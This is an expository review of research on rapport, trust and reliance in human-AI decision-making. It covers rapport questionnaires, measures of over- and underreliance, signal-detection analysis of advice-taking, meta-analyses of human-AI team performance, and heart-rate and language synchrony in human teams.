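# Does felt rapport with an AI predict good joint decisions or miscalibrated trust?

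## What do rapport, trust and reliance mean here?

Rapport is the quality of an interaction in which partners like each other, feel good and are well coordinated. Psychologists first studied it between people, such as therapists and patients, and researchers now also study it between people and machines. It matters for decisions because people often judge a working partner by how well they get on. Rapport has also long been thought to give one person influence over another, which is welcome as long as the person with the influence is right. Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal (1990), in *The Nature of Rapport and Its Nonverbal Correlates*, noted that earlier writers had linked it to suggestibility under hypnosis and to patients' compliance with medical treatment.

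Suppose a tenant who has to move for a new job goes through her lease with an AI assistant. The replies are friendly, reuse her phrases and refer back to the job and the moving date. After twenty minutes she has enjoyed the exchange and feels the assistant has understood her situation. She had read the notice period as three months, but she goes with the assistant's answer of one month. That answer is wrong, and she ends up owing two months' rent on an empty flat.

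Her sense of getting on well with the assistant may have been related to the quality of the decision. A person at ease with a partner may explain more and ask more, which gives errors more chances to surface. Or that ease may have kept her from going back to the lease. We can't tell from her case alone, because the same conversation would have looked like good teamwork if the answer had been correct. To compare many such conversations, we need to separate four things that are mixed together in hers: how the exchange felt, what the person expected of the assistant, what they did with its answer, and whether the decision was right.

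### The parts of rapport

Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal divided rapport into mutual attention, positivity and coordination. Attention means that the partners focus on each other and are interested in what the other says or does. Positivity is friendliness and caring. Coordination is the sense of being "in sync", where turns pass smoothly and each partner can predict the other. The components usually occur together, but they don't have to. Teenage boys about to start a verbal fight pay close attention to each other but are not at all friendly. People on a busy crosswalk coordinate their steps without any interest in one another, and old friends can time their turns very well during a heated argument.

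The importance of each component changes as a relationship develops. With a stranger, people expect courtesy and forgive some awkwardness, so positivity and attention account for most of the rapport they feel. Later they expect interactions to run smoothly, and coordination matters more than positivity. If the same is true with machines, an AI assistant's friendliness should account for much of the rapport a person feels in the first hours of using it. This is an extrapolation, because the 1990 account covers only rapport between people.

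The paper also argues, more relevantly to the tenant, that a partner who displays interest and warmth without feeling either can still make the other person feel rapport. Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal thought coordination was harder to feign, because it depends on an ability to adopt the other's perspective and its cues are harder to control consciously. A chatbot can easily produce warm wording. It is much less clear whether smooth turn-taking in a chat window requires anything like perspective-taking, so it would be rash to treat coordination with an AI as the honest signal it may be between people.

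The same authors held that rapport exists only in the interaction and is not a personal trait. This is hard to apply to an AI, because it is an open question whether there is any friendliness on the machine's side. Researchers can, however, measure felt rapport, which is one partner's own report of how the interaction went.

Later work has changed the components of rapport. Kellogg Insight's *A Key Ingredient for Making Teams Soar* (2026) describes a study of two-pilot flight crews that used three: interpersonal liking (how positively the partners regard each other), emotional positivity (how upbeat the exchange is) and interpersonal coordination (how closely behaviour, language and pace match in time). Attention is no longer a separate component, and positivity has been split into liking and emotional positivity. The split is sensible because two pilots can have an upbeat exchange without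 much liking each other.

### How questionnaires score it

*Validation of a Multi-level Self-Report Rapport Scale* (Reverdy, Silem and Cassell, 2026) presents a recent instrument for human groups. Groups of four French speakers planned things such as a festival programme and a sightseeing trip, then rated the group as a whole and each other member separately, from 1 to 7. The nine items about a single partner cover all three of the 1990 components. Two of the nine are reverse-worded ("Our interaction was unfriendly"), so a person who agrees with everything does not automatically get a high score. Each member rates every other, so each pair has two scores, which can differ.

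In *Connection-Coordination Rapport (CCR) Scale*, Lin, Dinner and colleagues (2025) set out to measure rapport between people and robots. They gathered 67 candidate words and phrases from dictionaries, research papers and members of the public, and cut them to 27. They had 288 people each watch one short video of a person with a robot and rate how far each item was present. The answers fell into two factors, or groups of items that people tend to answer alike. "Connection" ended up with twelve items and "Coordination" with six. *Multimodal Rapport Estimation in Real-World HRI* (2026) notes that the Coordination factor covers both attention and coordination from the 1990 account, while Connection covers positivity.

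| Component in 1990 | Reverdy and colleagues, human groups | Lin and colleagues, robots | Flight crews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positivity | "Our interaction was warm" | Connection: warmth, friendliness, liking each other | Liking for the copilot; feeling happy, friendly, hopeful, optimistic |
| Mutual attention | "We were attentive to one another" | Coordination: attentiveness, focus, engagement | No separate rating |
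| Coordination | "Our interaction was fluid" | Coordination: smooth flow, equal participation | Feeling in sync with the copilot |

According to the University of Chicago's *Full-Length 18-Item CCR Scale*, the rater marks each item from 1 to 5. The researcher averages the items within each factor, then takes the mean of the two averages as the rapport score. If the tenant's ratings average 5 for Connection and 3 for Coordination, her score is 4. A neighbour who found the assistant distant but easy to work with might average 3 and 5, and would also score 4. If only one factor is related to good decisions, the combined score would obscure that, so an evaluation should report the two separately, as Lin and colleagues allow.

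The scale leaves out "trust", one of the 27 candidate words, because answers to it correlated with each factor rather than mainly with one. This helps anyone studying how rapport relates to trust, since a rapport scale with a trust item would correlate with trust by construction. "Understanding" was dropped for the same reason, which is odd because the scale's definition of rapport begins with a feeling of mutual understanding. As a result, no item directly measures the tenant's strongest impression, that the assistant had understood her, though "empathy" comes closest. To rate "liking each other", the rater has to judge the machine's half of the relationship as well as the human's.

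### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

The standard definition of trust in machines comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people work with automated systems. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, and the review connects trust to it using a model from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an act if circumstances permit. For example, the tenant believes that the assistant has processed the whole lease, trusts it to get the date right, intends to follow its answer, and sends the letter.

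Trust makes reliance more likely but does not guarantee it. An operator may trust an automatic system but not use it, because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it is more trouble than it is worth. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out that a person may also have to rely on a system they do not much trust. A trust questionnaire therefore cannot replace a record of what people did.

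Researchers do not always separate trust from reliance. Some define trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, which is closer to an intention, and others count the behaviour itself as "demonstrated trust". An attitude can also be mislabelled as reliance. In *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models*, De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025) built a questionnaire about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and named one of its two factors "reliance on LLMs". The factor's items cover, for example, whether the respondent tends to trust these models more than other people, which is an attitude by Lee and See's definition.

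Overreliance is accepting the AI's advice when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Lee and See used the older terms misuse and disuse for the corresponding failures with automation, and cited paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers as a case of disuse. Trust is calibrated when it matches the AI's reliability, both overall and case by case. Matching it case by case is harder. An assistant that answers nine in ten lease questions correctly deserves a fair amount of trust in general, but its answer about the notice period deserved none.

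### Trusting its competence, trusting it emotionally

Trust has at least two sides, a distinction AI researchers adopted from Daniel McAllister's work in the 1990s on trust between colleagues. *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (Shang, Hsieh and Shah, 2024) describes cognitive trust, or trust in competence, as a judgment of the partner's ability, reliability and integrity. It describes affective trust, or emotional trust, as resting on perceived benevolence and the user's emotional response. The tenant might think the assistant is good at reading contracts, which is a judgment about whether it can find a notice period. She might instead feel that it is on her side, which doesn't involve that judgment.

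The line between cognitive and affective trust is not firm. Shang and colleagues observe that two earlier teams classified benevolence and integrity differently, one as affective trust and the other as cognitive trust. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel* (2026) keeps ability, integrity and benevolence as separate judgments, and warns against assuming that a social impression relates equally to all of them. On Shang and colleagues' scale, which has people place an AI between pairs of opposite adjectives, the two kinds of trust correlated at 0.78. In De Duro and colleagues' final model, the correlation was 0.94, where 1 would make them indistinguishable. Some of De Duro and colleagues' checks pointed to a single factor, but they kept two, partly on theoretical grounds. Shang and colleagues also dropped the pair "unpleasant–likable", along with five others, because it did not belong clearly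 enough to one kind of trust. People who like an AI seem to find it hard to say whether they trust its skill or its intentions.

This blur is one way rapport could mislead. *Why do we Trust Chatbots* (2026) argues that users build trust partly from conversational form, such as politeness, rather than from demonstrated competence. By that argument, the tenant's good feeling raised her estimate of the assistant's skill. This is plausible, but testing it requires experiments that vary the assistant's manner while keeping its advice the same.

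Felt rapport is close to emotional trust, but rapport describes how an interaction went, while trust concerns what the partner will do. Someone can enjoy every conversation with a colleague and still check his calculations. Attachment differs from both. *Generative Confidants* (2026) describes it as a stronger emotional closeness, seen in users who mourned an AI companion after a software upgrade, and cautions that it can be mistaken for emotional trust.

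### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence, or to stop looking for that evidence. It leads to two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on bad advice, as the tenant did when she gave up her own correct reading. An error of omission is missing something because the machine did not flag it. The tenant would have made one if the assistant's summary had left out a clause on repainting the flat and she had never looked for it. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew let it drift off course for 24 hours.

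Automation bias is a tendency in a person, while overreliance is an event, so one does not prove the other. For example, someone who cannot read the language of a contract may reasonably accept a translation that turns out to be wrong. Raees and Papangelis list automation bias as one source of overreliance, alongside complacency, which means monitoring a system too little because it seems dependable. Omissions are also the harder error to observe. An experiment that records only whether people accept or reject advice misses them, because they happen when there is no advice to accept.

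### Measures that do not ask

Explicit measures of rapport or trust rely on what people say about it, while implicit measures rely on behaviour, language or bodily signals. Candidates for implicit measures include synchrony (the matching in time of partners' movements, speech or bodily signals) and linguistic alignment (the tendency to adopt each other's words, grammar or style). A measure can be implicit even if the person is aware of the process being measured. For example, the tenant may know that she has started to copy the assistant's phrases. Ratings by outside observers, which the CCR scale permits, fall between the two types because they don't require participants to report anything but still depend on the observers' impressions.

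Researchers want such measures because self-report has known weaknesses. People cannot always tell what influenced them. If someone asked the tenant why she accepted the one-month answer, she would probably cite the clear explanation, and she might be wrong. Timing is another problem, because most questionnaires come after the event. Reverdy and colleagues cite the view that people know their inner states largely through their own behaviour and that this access can fade by the end of an interaction. They also cite work suggesting that first and last impressions weigh too heavily in later judgments. A running record of the tenant's behaviour might show that she stopped checking at minute six, which a rating at minute twenty cannot show.

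There is still one strong argument for self-report, which is that outside observers may miss what a person feels. Reverdy and colleagues point to earlier studies in which participants' and observers' ratings agreed poorly. Implicit signals are also ambiguous. A person who copies the assistant's phrases could like it, defer to it, or just find its term for something handier. Under the definitions used here, an implicit measure of rapport also has to come from some part of the interaction other than accepting the AI's answer. A researcher could record acceptance without asking participants anything, but acceptance is what a rapport measure is supposed to predict, so using it as the measure would make the prediction circular.

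## How can one tell whether a joint decision was good and trust was deserved?

Unlike most records of AI use, the tenant's case includes the answer she reached before she saw the assistant's. Because that answer was correct, we know the advice made her decision worse. If she had asked the assistant before opening the lease, she would have sent the same letter, but we couldn't tell whether she would have read the clause correctly without the advice.

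### Two answers with advice in between

Researchers fill this gap by having participants answer alone first, then see the AI's advice and give a final answer. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) used this design in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. Their 200 participants each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or made up by crowd-workers. Participants also rated their confidence before seeing the AI's verdict, and earned 12 cents for each correct decision on top of a fixed fee.

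The AI in this experiment could classify 86% of reviews correctly, but the researchers chose a set on which it was right only half the time, so that every participant received plenty of wrong advice. This is a sensible way to study how people handle errors, but it makes the pairs' overall accuracy a poor guide to ordinary use, where the same AI would be wrong far less often.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that people asked to answer before seeing the AI's advice may cling to their first guess, and that many real decisions have no independent first answer. Researchers can instead show the case and the advice together, then compare the results with those of people who worked alone. This is closer to how most people use an assistant, but it shows only the average effect of the advice, not whether a particular person changed their mind.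 Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked for an answer both before and after the advice.

### Scoring the disagreements

When a question has two options and a person's first answer differs from the advice, exactly one of the answer and the advice is right. The person can then switch to the advice or keep the first answer, which gives four possible outcomes.

| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Outcome |
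|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance (underreliance) |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |

Schemmer and colleagues built two rates from these outcomes:

relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance ÷ (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + overreliance)

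Relative AI reliance is how often people who started out wrong switched to the AI's correct advice. Relative self-reliance is how often people who started out right kept their answer when the AI's advice was wrong. Someone who always followed the AI would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

Neither rate counts cases in which the first answer and the advice were the same. If the tenant had read one month herself and the assistant had confirmed it, her final answer would match the assistant's even if she had ignored its advice. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) note in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* that nobody can infer reliance from such a case. A person whose first answers match the AI's on 80 of 100 questions and who never changes an answer still agrees with the AI 80% of the time. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues found this problem in data from 330 clinicians and about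 15,000 decisions in *Under what influence*. Agreement with the AI reached 81%, but their index of how far the advice had raised agreement above its starting level never exceeded 0.27.

When the person and the AI make the same mistake, the AI's agreement may stop the person from looking further, which is one form of automation bias. The two rates don't measure this because they leave these cases out.

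A simpler measure is the switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the share of initial disagreements in which the person moved to the AI's answer. It excludes the uninformative cases where the two already agreed, but it doesn't distinguish switches that correct mistakes from switches that introduce them. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of the 22 studies they reviewed reported relative AI reliance, while eight reported agreement and eight reported switching. Terms vary too. One scheme in their review labels the move from a wrong first answer to right advice "beneficial over-reliance", so two studies that both report overreliance may have counted opposite things.

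### Discrimination and willingness

In the hotel experiment, participants who saw the AI's verdict without an explanation mostly turned its advice down, whether it was right or wrong. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they accepted its advice 29.6% of the time (relative AI reliance). When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 71.9% of the time (relative self-reliance) and gave it up 28.1% of the time. Schemmer and colleagues took the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but this group accepted wrong advice almost as often as right advice.

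Signal detection theory separates the two things that are mixed together here, namely how well a person tells right advice from wrong and how readily they accept advice of any kind. Let H be the share of right advice that a person accepts after a disagreement, and F the share of wrong advice. H is then the same as relative AI reliance, and F is one minus relative self-reliance. The standard formulas, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives them, are:

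d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. d′ measures discrimination and is zero when a person accepts right and wrong advice equally often. The criterion, c, is positive when the person is reluctant to accept advice and negative when they accept it readily. The hotel participants' average rates give a d′ of about 0.04 and a c of about 0.56.

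A second group in that experiment also saw which words had influenced the AI. Their average rates give a d′ of about 0.23 and a c of about 0.40, so the explanations seem to have made people more willing to accept advice and perhaps slightly better at judging it. I would not rely on the apparent improvement in judgment, because these values come from group averages and the rise in relative AI reliance was only borderline significant.

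Other experiments have found that people became more willing to accept advice without getting better at judging it. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, participants who received the most information about an automated adviser were more inclined to agree with it than those who received the least, but they were no better at telling when it was right. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that explanations containing examples raised relative AI reliance but lowered relative self-reliance, so measuring only the first would have made the explanations look like an improvement.

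Calculating d′ can be difficult when each person faces only a few wrong answers. For example, someone who rejects all four pieces of wrong advice has an F of zero, and z(0) is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes the usual correction, which adds a half to the count and one to the total. This person's F becomes 0.5 ÷ 5, or 10%.

### What happens when people accept more of everything

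Suppose that rapport does nothing except make people readier to accept advice. (Whether a warm manner really has this effect is a matter for experiments, which a later section covers.) Let A be the number of disagreements in which the AI is right and P the number in which the person is right. The number of right final decisions among the disagreements is:

H × A + (1 − F) × P

Now let rapport raise both acceptance rates by the same amount, δ. The person gains δ × A decisions by accepting more right advice and loses δ × P by accepting more wrong advice. So:

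change in right decisions = δ × (A − P)

H and F cancel out, so the result doesn't depend on how discerning the person was to begin with. The number of wrong answers they accept always goes up, by δ × P.

Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 30 of 100 two-option decisions, and the person goes from switching to the AI's answer 50% of the time to 70%, whether the AI is right or wrong. The effect on accuracy depends on which of them tends to be right when they disagree.

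| Among the 30 disagreements | AI right in 24, person in 6 | AI right in 12, person in 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions at 50% switching | 15 | 15 |
| Right decisions at 70% switching | 18.6 | 13.8 |
| Change in right decisions | +3.6 | −1.2 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 3, rising to 4.2 | 9, rising to 12.6 |

In the first case, rapport goes with both better decisions and more overreliance. Two teams studying the same participants could correctly report different results, one that people who got on well with the AI decided better and the other that they accepted more of its errors. Nobody's judgment has improved in either case, since d′ is zero before and after.

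A − P is the number of questions by which the AI outscores the person when each works alone, because questions that both got right add equally to both scores. A general willingness to accept advice therefore improves joint decisions when the AI is better than the person at the task and worsens them when it is worse, regardless of how pleasant the AI is to deal with.

Schoeffer and colleagues prove a closely related result. If people can't tell right advice from wrong, and the AI is right more than half the time, their expected accuracy rises linearly with the share of advice they accept but never exceeds the AI's own. They also show that one can learn little from accuracy alone about how people relied on the AI. For example, if an AI is right 70% of the time, a group that accepts 30% of its advice, all of it right, gets 60% of its decisions correct. So does a group that accepts 90% and rejects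 only advice that was right.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) seems to be a real example of the first column. Explanations raised the study's overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on whether participants followed the advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice, and participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%).

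So far every error has counted the same. In the first column, the extra switching corrected 4.8 wrong answers and spoiled 1.2 right ones, a ratio of four to one. If spoiling an answer does more than four times as much harm as correcting one does good, the person is worse off despite making more right decisions. That is plausible for a tenant who risks two months' rent on one clause. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* therefore treats overreliance as a criterion for accepting advice that is too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one that is too strict. Suspicion can also do harm. In Peters and Scharlau's (2025) *Interacting with fallible AI*, participants told to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice in an image-classification task did worse than those given neutral instructions.

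The assumption of a single δ may be wrong. A person at ease with an assistant might ask more follow-up questions and therefore accept more right advice without accepting more wrong advice. They might also explain their situation more fully and get better advice, which would change A and P. An experiment on rapport should therefore estimate the rise in acceptance separately for right and wrong advice, and check whether the advice stayed the same.

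### What a pair has to beat

A pair's score means little without something to compare it with. Continuing the first column, suppose that in 63 of the 70 cases where the two agreed from the start, they were both right. The person alone would get 69 of the 100 decisions right, and the AI alone would get 87. The pair gets 78 at 50% switching and 81.6 at 70%, which is better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. If the person resolved every disagreement correctly, the pair would get 93.

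*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) uses "augmentation" for when a person and an AI together outperform the person alone, and "synergy" for when they outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) sets a more demanding benchmark, the best performance achievable with the information in the person's and the AI's predictions.

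The right baseline depends on the realistic alternative. If the law requires a doctor to make the diagnosis, the doctor working alone is a fair baseline. In a study of rapport, though, the person working alone is too easy a baseline, because almost anything that makes people defer to a good AI will beat it.

### How pairs have done so far

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, most of which did not use generative AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports the main results in Hedges' g, which measures differences in standard deviations. Human-AI pairs did better than people working alone by 0.64 but worse than the better of the two by 0.23. Pairs outperformed both the person and the AI when the person was the stronger of the two (+0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger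 (−0.54). *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the losses occurred in decision tasks, while pairs gained in content creation. It also notes that the 2022–23 experiments alone showed no overall effect, which could have raised hopes that the losses were fading.

The update does not support that hope. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers only generative AI and used AI agents to find and screen studies and extract the data. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, human-AI pairs beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI by itself, pairs fell short of the better of the two by 0.35. The uncertainty range for that figure (0.18 to 0.52) includes the old value of 0.23, so there is no good evidence that the shortfall has grown. Results also varied enormously between experiments, and the analysis covers only peer-reviewed studies, which usually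 test models that are no longer the strongest by the time of publication.

Stronger models make such scores harder to interpret. As an AI improves, it is right in more of its disagreements with the user, so A grows relative to P and simply deferring to the AI raises accuracy by more. An evaluation that measures only accuracy will then give uncritical users increasingly high ratings, although they would be the least likely to notice an error.

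*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting deepfakes, where the AI gave a verdict instead of holding a conversation. People's first answers differed from the AI's in about a third of cases: the AI was right in 21% of all cases and the person in 13%. When they differed, people accepted right advice 34% of the time and wrong advice 20% of the time. This gives a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, meaning that people could discriminate a little between right and wrong advice but were reluctant to accept either. If rapport raised their acceptance of both by ten percentage points, every 100 decisions would include 0.8 more right ones and 1.3 more cases of overreliance.

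Berger and colleagues also tested a procedure without advice. A person and an AI answer independently, and if they differ, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. This beat the usual advice format in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. The pooled rates suggest that it did so mainly because tie-breakers sided with the AI more often than people who took advice, in datasets where the AI was usually right. Tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong, a d′ of about 0.48, so they were hardly better than people who took advice at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. This explanation is simpler than that of Berger and colleagues, who attribute the advantage partly to people's poor discrimination between right and wrong advice.

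### When the advice comes out of a conversation

This scoring assumes that the AI gives an answer and the person accepts or rejects it. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B. Alone, people got 55.5% right. GPT-4o, which scored 71% by itself, raised their performance by an estimated 24 percentage points, and Llama-3.1-8B, which scored only 39%, raised it by an estimated 16. People improved even on questions that the AI could not solve alone. When Riedl and Weidmann applied the same analysis to an older dataset of one-way advice, pairs did worse than people working alone on every question the AI got wrong.

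The contrast offers some support for the view that good interaction matters, although both models are old and the two datasets involved different tasks and people. It also shows that the four outcomes omit cases where the person and the AI both start out wrong and work their way to the right answer. Schemmer and colleagues deliberately excluded these cases because they considered them collaboration, not reliance. These may be the most interesting cases for a study of rapport, which should count them separately and report final accuracy beside the two rates.

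It is also harder to tell what counts as one piece of advice in a conversation. Raees and Papangelis observe that the existing measures come mostly from classification tasks with a fixed right answer, and that few studies follow reliance over repeated use. An assistant that goes through a lease makes a dozen claims, some right, some wrong and some incomplete. To score the tenant's twenty-minute conversation properly, a researcher would need the tenant's own view of each clause beforehand, a lawyer's answer on each, and a record of which ones the tenant went back to check.

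## Do people who are in step with each other decide better together?

Researchers who study human teams can avoid some of these scoring problems by setting a task with a known answer or asking an expert to judge the result. The flight-crew study mentioned earlier used experts. Sally Blount, Jeffrey Sanchez-Burks and colleagues observed 41 pilots, who flew 203 simulator sessions in 38 pairings. The scenarios trained crews to adapt to unusual events. After each session, the pilots rated the study's three components of rapport, and an instructor scored the crew from 1 (poor) to 4 (outstanding).

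According to Kellogg Insight, liking, positivity and coordination each correlated with the instructors' scores. But pilots who felt in sync also tended to like each other and enjoy the session, so the separate correlations can't show which mattered. When the researchers analysed all three together, only coordination predicted the score. Liking and positivity were associated with how well the pilots thought they had flown, and the instructors did not always agree with those self-assessments. A single combined rapport score would have hidden this difference.

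However, this study measured coordination by having the pilots rate, after the session, how in sync they had felt. Michigan Ross' *The Science of Sync* confirms this and reports that the study appeared in the journal *Team Performance Management*. A crew that had just landed well may have remembered the flight as better coordinated than it was. The instructors may also have scored crews higher just for looking smooth. Each pairing flew about five sessions on average, so the 203 sessions amount to far fewer independent observations.

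To learn what coordination consisted of, the researchers had coders who did not know the study's purpose watch videos of 20 landings, the ten that pilots had rated highest for coordination and the ten they had rated lowest. The well-coordinated crews laughed more and talked more, in particular giving more commands, observations and suggestions. Blount contrasts a pilot who gives up on an unhelpful partner with one who says "I see that. What do you see?" If that contrast is typical, feeling in sync came partly from exchanging information, which would explain why it predicted performance and liking did not.

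### How researchers calculate synchrony

Synchrony, unlike the pilots' ratings, is calculated from recordings. A common method for two people is cross-correlation. The researcher records the time between each person's successive heartbeats and calculates how closely the two records rise and fall together, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. One person may respond a moment after the other, so the researcher repeats the calculation with one record shifted forwards or backwards by different delays. Gordon, Gilboa and colleagues (2020), in *Physiological and Behavioral Synchrony Predict Group Cohesion and Performance*, used delays of up to three seconds and averaged the results for the three pairs in each group of three.

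Larger groups are harder to describe pair by pair, so some researchers use multidimensional recurrence quantification analysis, which handles all members at once. Tomashin, Gordon and Wallot (2022), in *Interpersonal Physiological Synchrony Predicts Group Cohesion*, explain it with made-up readings from three people at four moments: (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1), (2, 3, 1) and (25, 40, 99). The steps are:

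1. Treat the three readings at each moment as one point in space.
2. Measure the distance between every two points. Moments 1 and 2 are identical, moment 3 is 2.2 away from both, and moment 4 is more than 100 away from all the others.
3. Choose a threshold, here 3, and call two moments recurrent if they are closer than that.
4. Mark the recurrent moments in a four-by-four grid. Ten of the 16 cells are recurrent, counting each moment's match with itself, so the recurrence rate is 62.5%.
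5. See how the marked cells cluster. Nine of the ten have a marked cell directly above or below, which gives a "laminarity" of 90% and means that the group tended to stay in one state for a while.

Real analyses also add delayed copies of each record, so that a point describes a short stretch of time.

This method compares the group with its own earlier states, rather than comparing members directly with each other. If two members' heart rates moved in opposite directions in a regular pattern, the group would keep returning to the same states and could score highly. A high score therefore means that the group's joint pattern was stable or repetitive, which is not quite what most people mean by being in step.

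Researchers need to know how much synchrony would appear without any interaction. Two people's hearts may speed up together, for example, because both heard the same loud beat. Gordon and colleagues estimated this baseline by pairing each participant with people from other groups, which gave 9,732 artificial pairs. The average correlation was 0.142 in real pairs and 0.050 in artificial ones, so about a third of the correlation in real pairs did not depend on being in the same group.

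Another control shuffles the readings in each record into random order. In *Investigating Conversational Dynamics*, Fusaroli and Tylén (2015) preferred this for conversations because turns taken from another conversation would have the wrong length. They also cite simulations in which shuffling was the stricter control for data such as words. For heart rates, shuffling is probably the less strict control. A heart rate drifts slowly, so neighbouring readings resemble each other even in someone sitting alone, and shuffling destroys that pattern along with any link between people. A better control would shift each member's record by a different amount of time, which keeps each person's rhythm and changes only the timing between members.

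Language needs a different calculation. Language style matching, which Gonzales, Hancock and Pennebaker (2010), in *Language Style Matching as a Predictor of Social Dynamics in Small Groups*, introduced as an automatic measure, compares how often people use function words such as "the", "with" and "not". These words carry little content, so two people can match on them whatever they are talking about. If p₁ and p₂ are the percentages of each person's words that fall into one category, then:

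style matching = 1 − |p₁ − p₂| ÷ (p₁ + p₂)

Suppose personal pronouns make up 5.7% of one person's words and 6.4% of the other's. The difference is 0.7 and the sum is 12.1, so the score is 1 − 0.7/12.1, or 0.942. The researcher repeats this for nine categories and averages the results. For a group, the researcher compares each member's percentages with those of everyone else combined. Because the formula divides by the sum, the same difference lowers the score more when the words are rare. Negations at 1.0% and 1.7% would score only 0.741. Scores vary little in practice. Gonzales and colleagues' groups averaged 0.88 with a standard deviation of 0.03, so "high" and "low" groups differ by only a few hundredths. The formula doesn't account for timing, so it measures linguistic alignment and not synchrony in the strict sense.

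### Heart rates and a hidden answer

Groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows and neglect what only one member knows. Psychologists study this with a "hidden profile", a problem whose best answer emerges only if members pool their information. Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt (2024), in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, cite a meta-analysis of 65 such studies, which found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information.

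In one experiment, groups of three to six strangers chose one of three candidates for a university post while wearing heart-rate sensors. Everyone's sheet listed three good points about candidate A and six each about B and C. Three members also each had one good point about A, one bad point about B and one bad point about C that no one else knew. Only a group that pooled these facts could see that A had six good points and no bad ones, while B and C each had six good points and three bad ones. Of the 44 groups in the final analysis, 23 chose A.

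The researchers then tried to predict which groups had succeeded. Their program based each prediction on the results of the five other groups with the most similar recurrence measures. They built this rule on two-thirds of the groups, tested it on the remaining third, and repeated this with many different splits.

| What the program used | Median accuracy |
|---|---|
| Heart rates during the discussion | 73% |
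| Those heart rates plus questionnaires | 67% |
| Heart rates before the discussion | 60% |
| Length of discussion and group size | 57% |
| Questionnaires about the group | 53% |
| Heart rates during the discussion, shuffled | 50% |

The questionnaires asked, for example, how well the members had worked together and whether it was safe to voice an unpopular view in the group. None of them was a rapport scale, but they asked about similar things. Always guessing that a group had succeeded would have been right 52% of the time, so the members' reports by themselves were almost useless for telling good decisions from bad ones.

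The advantage of heart rates over questionnaires is less certain than it looks. Each test used a third of the 44 groups, or about 15, so 73% accuracy means 11 right and 53% means eight. The paper gives tiny p-values for such differences, but these come from 600 tests on overlapping subsets of the same 44 groups, so they are little help in predicting how the program would do with new groups. If we treat the 73% as 32 right out of 44, the uncertainty runs from about 58% to 84%.

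Sharika and colleagues expected more synchrony in the successful groups, but the result doesn't show that. The program only looks for groups that resemble each other, and the researchers acknowledge that its success does not depend on high or low values as such. The pattern of heart rates probably contained some information about whether a group would find the right candidate, but it is still unclear whether the better groups were more or less in step.

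### Feeling like a team

The drumming study by Gordon and colleagues did not involve a decision. They asked 51 groups of three students to drum along to a beat, which was steady for about half the groups and too erratic to follow for the others. Members of the steady-beat groups felt more cohesive afterwards than members of the other groups (4.26 against 3.85 on a six-point scale), though they had also known each other slightly better beforehand. Heartbeat synchrony rose by about the same amount with either beat, and it predicted cohesion independently of which beat the groups heard.

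Heartbeat synchrony also predicted "performance" in a later task where the groups improvised, measured by how often members hit their drums within 30 milliseconds of each other. This measure is itself a kind of synchrony. It would be a sensible measure of success for a band, but it doesn't show whether people who are in step make better choices.

Tomashin and colleagues combined 45 of the drumming groups with 42 groups that had ranked 15 items by how useful they would be for surviving after a plane crash. An increase in heartbeat synchrony predicted cohesion in both tasks. The ranking was a joint decision, but the researchers related synchrony only to how members felt about the group, not to how good their ranking was.

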